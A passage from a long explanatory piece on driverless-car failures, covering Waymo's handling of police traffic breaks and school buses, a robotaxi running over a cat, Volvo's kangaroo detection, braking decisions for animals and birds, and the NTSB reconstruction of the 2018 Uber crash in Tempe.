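If wrongly going is 100 times as bad, p has to fall below 1/101. With the 20-second average and no other evidence, this takes about 92 seconds. Usually the truck passes and the officer comes back into view long before that. If not, the car could ask remote assistance staff to check the recording to see whether the officer had left.

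Waiting also raises the risk of being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In six of them, another driver rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle. Drivers can fairly easily anticipate a car standing at a stop line, though.

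### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November 2026, the day Waymo finished its update, another of its cars tried to pass a line of police vehicles near San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280, slowing traffic so that officers could clear debris from the road. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers used their vehicles to block the Waymo, which then stayed back with the other traffic.

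The state's DMV likewise described an attempt to pass CHP units, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV cited the incident when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Rivers writes that the car also drove briefly on the shoulder, which neither agency mentions in these accounts.

In a typical traffic break, as Hogan describes it, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, and drivers are supposed to stay behind it. The officer signals this through the car's movement, without arm gestures or a road-closed sign, so a gesture classifier that looks for people would miss it.

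The weaving leaves gaps. A patrol car moving sideways at 2 metres a second takes about 7 seconds to cross four lanes, each 3.6 metres wide, so an edge lane can be open for up to 14 seconds before the car returns. A planner that treats the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle might classify passing it through the open lane as ordinary overtaking. The software has to use both the flashing lights and the weaving to recognise the whole width of the road as closed, including the empty lanes.

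Video of the I-280 incident fits this explanation. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating before a cruiser swerved into the gap. The hesitation may mean the software had detected something unusual. Google's old rule of slowing down when unsure would have been enough if the car had applied it to overtaking, because the car could have stayed behind the patrol cars without understanding what they were doing.

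A more specific rule would be hard to write. If the car could never pass a police vehicle with flashing lights, it would get stuck behind every one parked on the shoulder. The rule has to distinguish between police vehicles that are parked, those that are controlling traffic, and those that are chasing somebody and need other cars to move aside.

Waymo designed the November update for junctions where someone directs traffic by hand. The I-280 incident happened on a freeway, so it doesn't show that the update failed. The incident still illustrates how narrow such a fix can be, because a car could read every hand signal correctly and miss an order that police give with their vehicles.

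The same applies to scenes where police have no time to direct traffic. According to Police1, a Waymo drove through a standoff in Los Angeles in December 2025 while officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint. Most human drivers would know from the guns and the position of the patrol cars to stay away.

### School buses and a remedy that fell short

A school bus's stop signals are much simpler than a traffic officer's directions. When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out an arm with a stop sign, and other drivers generally have to wait until both signals end. The signals look much the same on every bus, and nobody has to judge whether the bus has authority.

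In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that still got this wrong. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its arm. This resembles the Austin collision, since in both cases the car began to follow an order but stopped following it too early. But the description of the bus defect does not mention anything blocking the view, so memory may not have been the problem.

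Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* quotes Waymo's claim that updates made by 17 November 2025, before it filed the recall, had raised performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". The Austin school district disagreed and listed at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

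In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall fixed the defect. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. This shows that the remedy did not end the problem, but not whether it helped, because the cars have had much more time to commit violations since then.

Suppose NHTSA counted violations over about 13 school weeks before the update and 36 after it, with the same number of cars throughout. If the update had done nothing, 73 percent of the violations would fall in the later period. If it had halved the weekly rate, 58 percent would still fall in that period, and a growing fleet would raise that share. To judge Waymo's claim about human drivers, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and have a comparable figure for human drivers.

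The school-bus case is a good reason for caution about recall 26E087. As in that case, Waymo finished the update before filing the recall and has published no failure rate for the situation the update was meant to fix. The new update may work better, but installing it on every car doesn't show that it does.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo called the two November recalls voluntary and described them as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That description is partly justified, since the company can correct every car in its fleet remotely.

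Waymo can also point to its wider record. It estimates that through 2025 its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI reviewed the 78 serious crashes and found the results consistent with such claims, since other drivers seemed to have caused most of them. When a Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious.

But the Austin collision was a mistake in the other direction, and it would not have counted as serious under that review's criteria because it caused no injury and set off no airbag. The I-280 incident would not have counted either, because nothing collided. As with snow in Google's early mileage, an overall rate shows little about a situation the cars seldom meet, so a city that wants to know whether the cars obey its officers needs a separate count.

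### Sending the order by radio

Police could avoid many of these problems by sending instructions to the cars directly. A digital message might tell every driverless car on one approach to a junction to wait until further notice, and the order would still apply if a passing truck blocked a car's view of the officer. The message would include a cryptographic signature to show who sent it, the lanes it covers, and an expiry time.

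California has taken a step towards this. Since July 2026, state law has let emergency officials send a company a message that marks out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This suits a fire or a standoff but is much too slow for an officer who gives drivers at a junction new instructions every 20 seconds.

Digital messages would be easier to use for a traffic break like the one on I-280, because officers plan it at least briefly and it covers a whole stretch of road for several minutes. A patrol car could broadcast "do not pass" whenever its crew starts one. The CHP told reporters that it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

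Direct messages would bring new risks. Someone with a stolen key could stop every driverless car in a district, or send them all down one street. A position error of a few metres could cause an order to be applied to the wrong lane. Officers would also have to operate a device while standing in traffic, and a hand signal might contradict a message they had forgotten to cancel. The car would need a rule for such conflicts, and the best one is probably to stop when either the signal or the message is an order to stop.

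The system would also take years to reach every police force, and some people who direct traffic will never have a transmitter. After a crash or during a power cut, the person directing traffic may be a road worker or a driver who got out to help.

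## Animals and birds: Volvo's kangaroos and a cat in San Francisco

Animals don't carry transmitters or obey signals, so a car can avoid them only by sensing them and predicting how they will move. In Australia, Volvo's software misjudged the distance to kangaroos on the road ahead. In San Francisco, a Waymo ran over a cat that was already underneath it.

### Why a hopping kangaroo looked farther away

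Drivers in Sweden hit a moose about 20 times a day, according to the World Economic Forum (2017), and Volvo developed its Large Animal Detection system because of such crashes. The system monitors the road for deer, elk and caribou. BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* reported that it had trouble identifying kangaroos, which account for 80 percent of Australia's collisions with animals. The models that used the system, the 2017 S90 and XC90, were production cars driven by people, not driverless cars as the headline says.

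David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, described the fault to the broadcaster ABC. When a kangaroo is in the air, he said, "it actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer". Matthews (2017) explains that the system used the ground as its reference point.

A single camera image gives the direction of an object but not its distance. Software can work out the distance if it assumes that the animal's feet are on a flat road. If the camera is at height h and the feet appear at a small angle θ below the horizon, measured in radians, the distance is

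D = h/θ

For a camera 1.5 metres up, feet that are 40 metres away appear 0.0375 radians below the horizon. If the animal jumps, its feet rise in the image and the angle gets smaller. Software that still assumes contact with the ground then calculates a distance of

D′ = D × h/(h − z)

where z is the height of the feet above the road. A kangaroo 40 metres away and half a metre off the ground seems to be 60 metres away. A car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 39 metres to stop on a dry road, so it has to brake immediately. The false estimate suggests that it has another 20 metres to spare.

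The error also makes the animal harder to track. If the kangaroo takes a quarter of a second to rise that half metre, it seems to move 20 metres farther away in that time, a speed of 80 metres a second. Software might reject such a speed as impossible and drop the track. Averaging the readings would avoid the sudden changes in distance but still put the animal too far away.

The Drive attributes the late discovery to Volvo's testing with moose, which stay fairly level with the road as they move. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a bounding deer also leaves the ground, and the system was supposed to detect deer.

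The software could check its distance estimate against the animal's apparent size, but Pickett pointed out that a kangaroo's shape changes between sitting by the road, standing and moving. If the software expects an upright animal 1.6 metres tall and the kangaroo is crouching at 0.8 metres, the calculated distance is twice the true one. Lidar and radar avoid both errors because they measure distance directly, wherever the animal's feet are.

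Pickett said the problem would not delay the arrival of driverless cars in Australia. That was reasonable, since engineers run local tests to find such faults and this one has known remedies, but it did not show that the fault had been fixed. Showing that would require, at least, measured distance errors for hopping kangaroos by day and at night. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) used the case to introduce a series on the safety of automated driving, as an example of a situation that the designers had not necessarily anticipated.

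### The cat under the Waymo

KitKat was a tabby who had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. A driverless Waymo ran over him shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. Three days later Waymo confirmed the collision and said a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". It also promised to donate to a local animal rights organisation, according to Mission Local (2025).

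The shop's security footage contradicts Waymo's account. Mission Local reported in December that the cat had been under the car, near its front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. Two witnesses had told the site in October that the cat sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds before going under it.

Waymo's own crash report to NHTSA, submitted in November, largely agrees with the video. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy, the events happened in this order:

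1. The car stopped at the kerb to pick up passengers.
2. As they boarded, the cat came from the pavement and sat partly under the front right corner.
3. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car, stepped partly into the road and reached for him.
4. The cat moved farther under the car, and the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement.
5. The car drove off, and its right rear tyre hit the cat.

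The cat was therefore under the car before it moved. "Darted" could describe his retreat towards the back, but Waymo's first statement left out everything that came before. The company later said it hadn't mentioned the pedestrian because it didn't want to suggest that she was to blame. That doesn't explain why Waymo said the cat darted under a departing car when he had already been there for 25 seconds.

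The pedestrian, Meg Brigman, told The New York Times that she had wondered whether to scream or hit one of the cameras, but froze (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025). She believes a human driver would have asked what was wrong. The only official remedy for a person outside the driverless car was to scan a QR code that led to a page of contact details, which was of little use in an emergency lasting 25 seconds.

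Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who specialises in automotive technology, told the newspaper that Waymo's cars could interpret an officer's hand signals but probably couldn't infer a problem from a woman crouching and looking underneath. Unlike an officer signalling to drivers, Brigman was trying to reach a cat, so the software would have had to work out from her behaviour that something was under the car.

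### The blind area close to a car

A sensor on the roof can't detect the road right next to the car because the bodywork is in the way. Suppose the sensor is at height H, and the front edge of the bonnet is at height b and a horizontal distance a ahead of it. The lowest clear line of sight over the bonnet meets the road at a distance

x = ab/(H − b)

beyond the front of the car. With H at 2 metres, b at 1 metre and a at 2.5 metres, the blind strip is 2.5 metres long. A cat 25 centimetres tall would be completely hidden within about 1.9 metres of the bumper.

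Lower sensors can cover this strip. Waymo spokeswoman Katherine Barna told the Times that the company designs its cars to have no blind spots around them, but confirmed that they have no sensors underneath. A car 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide therefore cannot sense about 9 square metres of road beneath it.

Missy Cummings, who heads the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. She argued that a driver who had seen the cat go under the car would have remembered him, but that an autonomous vehicle has no memory.

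This is a plausible account of what happened here, but it goes too far as a general description, because tracking software can keep an estimate of a hidden object for a while. The software may have detected the cat and then stopped tracking him once he was out of view, much as the Austin car seems to have lost the officer's order. Or it may never have detected him. Waymo's crash report describes the cat approaching, but the company could have learned that from the footage afterward, so the report doesn't show what the software had detected at the time.

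If the sensors cover every side of the car, the car's memory of what they detected could largely make up for the blind area underneath. A cat that goes under the car and doesn't come out must still be there, so the car should wait. If the sensors missed the cat leaving, the car would keep waiting until remote assistance staff checked the recording.

Brigman and the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, suggested fitting sensors under the cars. Such sensors would also detect an animal that had crept in while the car was parked and switched off, although road dirt might often block them.

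People are also at risk. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

The car that hit KitKat was reportedly travelling at 5 mph. At a gentle acceleration of 1.5 m/s², a car reaches that speed in about 1.5 seconds, after travelling 1.7 metres. There was very little time left once the car began to move, so the important decision was whether to set off.

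### How many points land on a cat

In the road ahead, a cat is in plain view but very small. For the upper lasers of the 64-laser Velodyne on Google's early cars, the average number of readings per turn on a cat standing side-on, 45 centimetres long and 25 centimetres high, at distance D (in metres) is about

N = 6,500/D²

The lower lasers, which cover the road close to the car, were half a degree apart instead of a third of a degree, so the last row of the table is somewhat lower than the formula gives. The right-hand column shows the highest speed from which a car can stop within the same distance on a dry road.

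| Distance to the cat | Average readings per turn | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.6 | 83 km/h |
| 30 m | 7 | 62 km/h |
| 20 m | 16 | 49 km/h |
| 10 m | 43 | 32 km/h |

These are upper limits, since a real cat doesn't fill a rectangle. At 50 metres the gap between neighbouring lasers is 29 centimetres, slightly more than the cat's height, so on about one turn in seven no laser hits the cat. If the cat faces the car and is only 15 centimetres wide, a laser that hits it records about one point.

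If the software needs ten points to treat a cluster as an object, it will detect the cat at about 25 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within that distance, with about 4 metres to spare. But it covers those 4 metres in three turns of the lidar, so the margin disappears if the software waits for a few more scans to confirm the object. Ten points also give little information about what the object is, a problem Google also had in telling a rock from crumpled paper.

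Newer lidars have more closely spaced beams, but the number of points on an object still falls with the square of its distance. A camera sharp enough to follow an officer's arm at 50 metres would show the cat at that distance as about 33 by 18 pixels, which may be enough to recognise it in daylight. At night, a camera depends on headlights, street lamps and some contrast between the cat and the road.

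Elon Musk described this problem in October 2026, when Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), he said the cars couldn't run later because Tesla was still working on avoiding pets, "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Limiting the hours is a sensible use of the operational design domain, although in winter it is dark long before 11 p.m. Lidar provides its own light, so it doesn't depend in the same way on the contrast between kitten and tarmac, but it gets even fewer points from a kitten than from a cat.

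### Other collisions with animals

*Waymo hits a dog*, by the animal welfare group No Kill Advocacy Center, reports at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals since mid-2021, with five deaths. That count seems to predate KitKat's death. Adding him and a dog that another Waymo killed in San Francisco about a month later gives at least 16 collisions and seven deaths by the end of 2025.

The table lists ten of Waymo's reports to NHTSA, from copies that Platform Aeronaut published. The reports' full numbers begin with 30270. Waymo often writes only "domestic animal", which presumably means a cat or dog.

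| Report | Month and place | Animal | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5762 | May 2023, San Francisco | Small dog | 23 mph | Ran in front of the car and died; test driver present |
| 8120 | June 2024, Arizona | Cat | 35 mph | Ran in front; the rear side of the car hit it |
| 8612 | August 2024, Phoenix | Dog | 20 mph | Car braked heavily; its rear side hit the dog |
| 10957 | May 2025, Phoenix | Domestic animal | 20 mph | Came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
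| 11698 | September 2025, Austin | Domestic animal | 16 mph | Came out from in front of a parked vehicle |
| 11840 | September 2025, Austin | Domestic animal | 26 mph | Came out from behind a parked vehicle |
| 12070 | October 2025, San Francisco | KitKat | 5 mph | Was under the stopped car |
| 13270 | November 2025, San Francisco | Domestic animal | 20 mph | Was in the car's lane |
| 15002 | May 2026, Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 28 mph | Ran from the kerb; car slowed but hit it |
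| 15249 | May 2026, Burlingame | Deer | 48 mph | Ran in from the right; car needed a tow |

Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* argues that automated vehicles are weakest in the last two feet beside the kerb. KitKat's death fits that argument, but in the other nine cases the car was already driving along the street. Seven of the ten happened after dark. The cars may detect animals less well at night, or there may just be more cats and deer about then. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many miles the cars drove at each hour.

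Parked vehicles hid the animal in three cases. In the faster of the two Austin collisions, the car was travelling at 26 mph on a narrow stretch with vehicles parked on both sides, according to Platform Aeronaut's copy. A car needs nearly 16 metres to stop from that speed. A dog running at 5 metres a second can cross the 1.5 metres between a parked car and the lane in 0.3 seconds, before the brakes engage. The car could stop for an animal that appears 8 metres ahead only at about 17 mph or less. A small child can come out from behind a parked car just as suddenly, so these collisions are also a warning about the car's speed on such streets.

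Two of the animals hit the side of the car near the back. At 35 mph, a car 4.7 metres long passes a point in 0.3 seconds, so the cat in Arizona reached the car's path just after the front had gone by. In the Phoenix case, Platform Aeronaut's copy describes heavy braking, which shows that the software responded to the dog. But braking keeps the car in the animal's path for longer. To choose between braking and continuing, the planner has to predict the dog's arrival to within a few tenths of a second, and a frightened dog may change direction in that time.

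The deer crash provides some evidence about how a self-driving car handles a large animal at a higher speed, which Google's duck encounter did not. A car at 48 mph needs about 44 metres to stop. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash description has no mention of braking, whereas the description of the Los Angeles collision includes the car slowing to yield. The deer may have appeared too late for any response, but the description omits how far away it was when the software first detected it. That distance would help to show whether a better system could have avoided the crash.

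Small animals rarely endanger the people in the car. Waymo (2025) examined three such collisions, including the cat in Arizona and the dog in Phoenix, and judged that each changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. Conservation of momentum gives a much smaller figure. If a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a stationary animal of mass m and carries it along, its speed falls by

Δv = vm/(M + m)

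Hitting a 4-kilogram cat slows a 2,200-kilogram car travelling at 35 mph by about 0.06 mph. Hitting a 60-kilogram deer at 48 mph slows the same car by about 1.3 mph, which is a small jolt, although the impact can wreck the front of the car. A moose is more dangerous than its mass suggests because its legs are so long that its body can come over the bonnet and through the windscreen.

### Birds and the cost of braking

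Most birds fly away before a car reaches them, so braking hard for them usually achieves nothing and can cause a crash. In November 2025 a Waymo was leaving a junction in San Francisco when it slowed for a flock flying low across the street. The SUV behind ran into it, according to Platform Aeronaut. Nobody reported an injury, but the Waymo had to be towed.

A month later, another Waymo in the city hit a bird in flight. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the report, the car detected the collision and stopped as it entered a junction, and a passenger car then hit it from behind. Stopping is right if the car may have hit a person, but a car that had reliably identified the object as a bird could have cleared the junction before stopping.

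Understanding AI examined 78 serious Waymo crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them. But half of those 48 happened at stop signs or traffic lights, so they are not evidence that the cars often brake unnecessarily.

The decision to brake depends on two costs. Let p be the probability that the car will have a harmful collision if it doesn't brake, C_hit the cost of that collision, and C_false the expected cost of braking when there was no need. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision. Then:

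- If the car doesn't brake, its expected cost is p × C_hit.
- If it brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.

Braking is better when p × C_hit is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false/(C_false + C_hit)

Suppose another car is following closely, and a hard stop has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a rear-end crash costing $15,000 on average, so C_false is $150. If hitting a deer costs $10,000 in damage and injuries, the threshold is 150/10,150, or about 1.5 percent, so the car should brake even if the deer will probably stay on the verge.

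For a bird that would do $10 worth of damage, the same formula gives a threshold of 94 percent. This is still too low, because the formula includes the risk from behind only when the braking turns out to be unnecessary, and the following driver may hit the car either way. Including the $150 in both cases changes the condition to p > C_false/C_hit. This makes almost no difference for the deer, but for the bird the ratio is 15. Since p can't exceed 1, the car should never brake hard for the bird with another car so close behind.

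A well-designed car may brake for birds partly because its software can't be certain they are birds. If hitting a person costs $10 million, the chance of a collision needed to justify braking falls to about 0.0015 percent. Suppose the software gives a shape on the road a 99.9 percent chance of being a bird and a 0.1 percent chance of being a small child who will not get out of the way. The car should brake, because 0.1 percent is more than 60 times the threshold. In such cases, it will stop for about a thousand birds for every child. Better classification would reduce these false alarms without making the car less cautious about people.

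The car can also wait before deciding whether to brake hard. If it is driving at 50 km/h on a dry road and a pigeon is sitting 35 metres ahead, it can ease off the accelerator and collect another second of data first. By then the pigeon has often gone. This works only if the car will still have enough room to stop, and the Tempe crash of 2018 showed the danger of building in a delay when it won't.

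The traffic behind matters just as much. If the road behind is empty, C_false might be only $1 for the passengers' discomfort and lost time, compared with $150 when a car is close behind. The planner should use the car's rear sensors when deciding how hard to brake. A gentle slowdown also gives a following driver time to react, so it can make sense when an emergency stop would not.

### Does the animal itself count?

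The examples so far have counted only damage to the car and harm to people. On that basis, if hitting a cat causes $50 in cleaning and repairs and a needless stop costs $150, the car shouldn't brake hard even if it is certain to hit the cat. If the software also assigns $2,000 to the cat's life, C_hit becomes $2,050 and the threshold for braking hard falls to about 7 percent.

The No Kill Advocacy Center has asked for legislation requiring autonomous vehicles to brake for cats and other small animals. Citing a 2022 study, *AI ethics: the case for including animals*, it argues that the technology already exists but nobody has used it. The case for giving animals some value is strong, because a cat or dog can suffer, its owner may grieve for it, and many human drivers already slow down for one. A company that assigns no value to animals is also making an ethical choice, even if only implicitly.

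The main argument against a braking requirement is that a hard stop can injure people, who count for more than a cat on nearly any view. This is a good reason to take the traffic behind into account, but not to give the animal no value. If the road behind is empty, C_false is $1, and hitting the cat would not damage the car, valuing the cat at even $50 lowers the threshold to about 2 percent. The choice of value matters most when there is another car behind but not very close.

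The cutoff for smaller animals is harder to set. Someone who accepts a figure of $2,000 for a cat may set a much lower one for a pigeon or a rat, and a robotaxi in a city centre can encounter dozens of pigeons in an hour. The lidar may also return too few points to tell a rat from a kitten until the car is close. A practical rule might be to treat every unidentified animal larger than a pigeon as a possible pet.

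None of these difficulties arose with KitKat. The car was standing at the kerb, so waiting a few more seconds would have caused almost no inconvenience and endangered nobody. If the software had kept track of the cat, placing even a very small value on his life would have been enough to make the car wait.

### How human drivers compare

Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times. If that means 300 animals, and people drive about 3 billion miles a year in the city, the rate is one animal death per 10 million miles. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles across all cities by the end of 2025, so its seven known animal deaths work out to about one per 24 million miles.

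This comparison favours Waymo, but it is very rough. With only seven deaths, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about one per 12 million miles to one per 60 million. At least one of the seven happened with a test driver aboard, so the miles from that trip aren't part of the driverless total. Both counts also miss animals that crawl away and die unnoticed. Waymo's other cities may have more or fewer loose pets than San Francisco.

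Musk nevertheless called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in October 2026 while promoting a Tesla robotaxi update designed to detect animals in difficult conditions at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'*). To support the comparison with Waymo, Tesla would have to publish data on its own animal collisions and the miles its robotaxis had driven after dark.

Large animals are a bigger danger to people, and human drivers have a poor record with them. According to the World Economic Forum, crashes involving animals kill about 200 people a year in the United States, and Australia has 20,000 crashes a year with kangaroos. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so 200 deaths is roughly one per 16 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect human drivers to have about 0.01 such deaths in the 170.7 million miles Waymo has driven. A record of zero would therefore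 be almost no evidence that Waymo's cars are safer around large animals, especially since they have driven mostly in cities and many of the worst crashes happen on fast rural roads at night.

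## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian the system kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running an experimental driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with a test driver at the wheel. The road was dry, the street lamps were on, and nothing stood between the car and Herzberg. The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

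The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's logs. The main accounts are its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation. They describe separate failures of perception, prediction, braking design and human supervision.

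### What the car recorded

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
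| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and staying still |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Same |

The test driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. Until the final fraction of a second, the car was slowing only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

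Radar supplied the first label, and lidar supplied all the others. Lidar gets only a few readings from an adult at 100 metres, so some early mistakes are unsurprising. By 2.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 50 metres away. At that distance, lidar would get roughly four times as many readings from her body, plus more from the bicycle. A person pushing a bicycle probably still fitted none of the system's categories well, but the NTSB does not identify what caused the wrong labels.

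Darkness only partly explains the crash. Video from the car shows Herzberg for just the last two seconds, but investigators found that the road was much better lit than it looks in the video. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer in similar dark clothes at the edge of the road. A colleague driving the car at 5 mph could see her from 194 metres, though the colleague knew what to look for.

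### Why each new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal, so the software assumed it would stay still and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed, so it treated her as stationary. If the new label lasted a moment longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path.

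The NTSB gives no reason for this design. One plausible reason is that a new label can mean the tracker has confused two objects, such as a parked van and a person stepping out from behind it. The van's past positions would then give the wrong speed for the person. But an object's past positions are still valid when only its label changes, so discarding them every time throws away useful data.

The lane widths in the crash report allow a rough reconstruction. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the kerb of the median when the car first detected her, and about 12.5 metres from it at impact, so she was walking at about 1.7 metres a second. At that pace she was 3.7 metres from the kerb at 5.2 seconds before impact and 5.4 metres from it at 4.2 seconds. A straight line through those two positions gives her distance from the kerb t seconds later:

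y = 5.4 + 1.7t

When the car arrived 4.2 seconds later, the pedestrian would be at 12.5 metres, near the middle of its lane, which ran from 10.2 to 14.3 metres. The software could have predicted the collision more than four seconds ahead without classifying her. This assumes she walked at a steady speed, which fits the times she entered the left lane and then the car's lane.

Radar could not make up for the lost positions because it measures speed along the line of sight, and Herzberg was moving almost at right angles to that line. At the first detection, she was moving at 1.7 metres a second, but her speed along the line of sight was only about 0.15 metres a second.

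The software was also not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. In one passage the NTSB cites this as a reason the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its fuller description suggests that the missing goal affected how the software predicted her path, not how it labelled her. The software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict from their movement that they would cross if their label stayed the same. The changing labels were therefore probably the bigger problem.

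Uber left jaywalkers out of the software's list of goals, even though it had good reason to expect people to cross at the crash site. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers said they met jaywalkers, and its driver training covered them. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

### One second without brakes

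The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. It then held back the brakes for one second by design, a step Uber called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the driver time to take over. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. As with braking for birds, the right threshold depends partly on the traffic behind, and other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing the braking might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. But suppression only made sense if something else could stop the car during that second.

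Even after the one-second delay, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. This is hard to defend, because a car that slows from 39 to 15 mph before hitting someone has lost about 85 percent of its kinetic energy.

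The limits on braking mattered about as much as the suppression. If braking can increase by only 5 m/s² each second, it takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. Without the suppression but with the same limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Immediate full braking would have stopped it in just under 21 metres, barely short of her. After a delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 15 mph.

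The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The brake module also could not resolve conflicting commands from the two systems. The problems were real, but Uber disabled the factory system without replacing all its functions.

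### The driver and the company

The test driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

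The NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment." She was distracted by her phone and also failed to monitor the driving system. The NTSB listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

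In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with the board's account of how routine driving wears down vigilance, but finds it inexplicable that the board then names the driver as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. He also argues that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the driver's mind.

His objection is strong where it concerns prevention. The driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and people are very bad at watching for rare failures. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. A second person watching the system from the passenger seat might have noticed the phone.

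But streaming a show is far more than a lapse of attention, and Uber's rules banned using a phone at the wheel. The NTSB does not assign blame, so the ranking also matters less than it may seem. The crash would probably not have happened without the distraction, and better supervision could have exposed the distraction much earlier.

Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but managers rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

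NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* found that Uber's self-driving group had a technical safety team, but no formal safety plan and no separate division or manager for operational safety. The head of operations also managed operational safety, without experience in safety management. As a result, nobody's main job was to consider what would happen if the software withheld braking while the driver was looking away.

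### Could the car have stopped for an unknown object?

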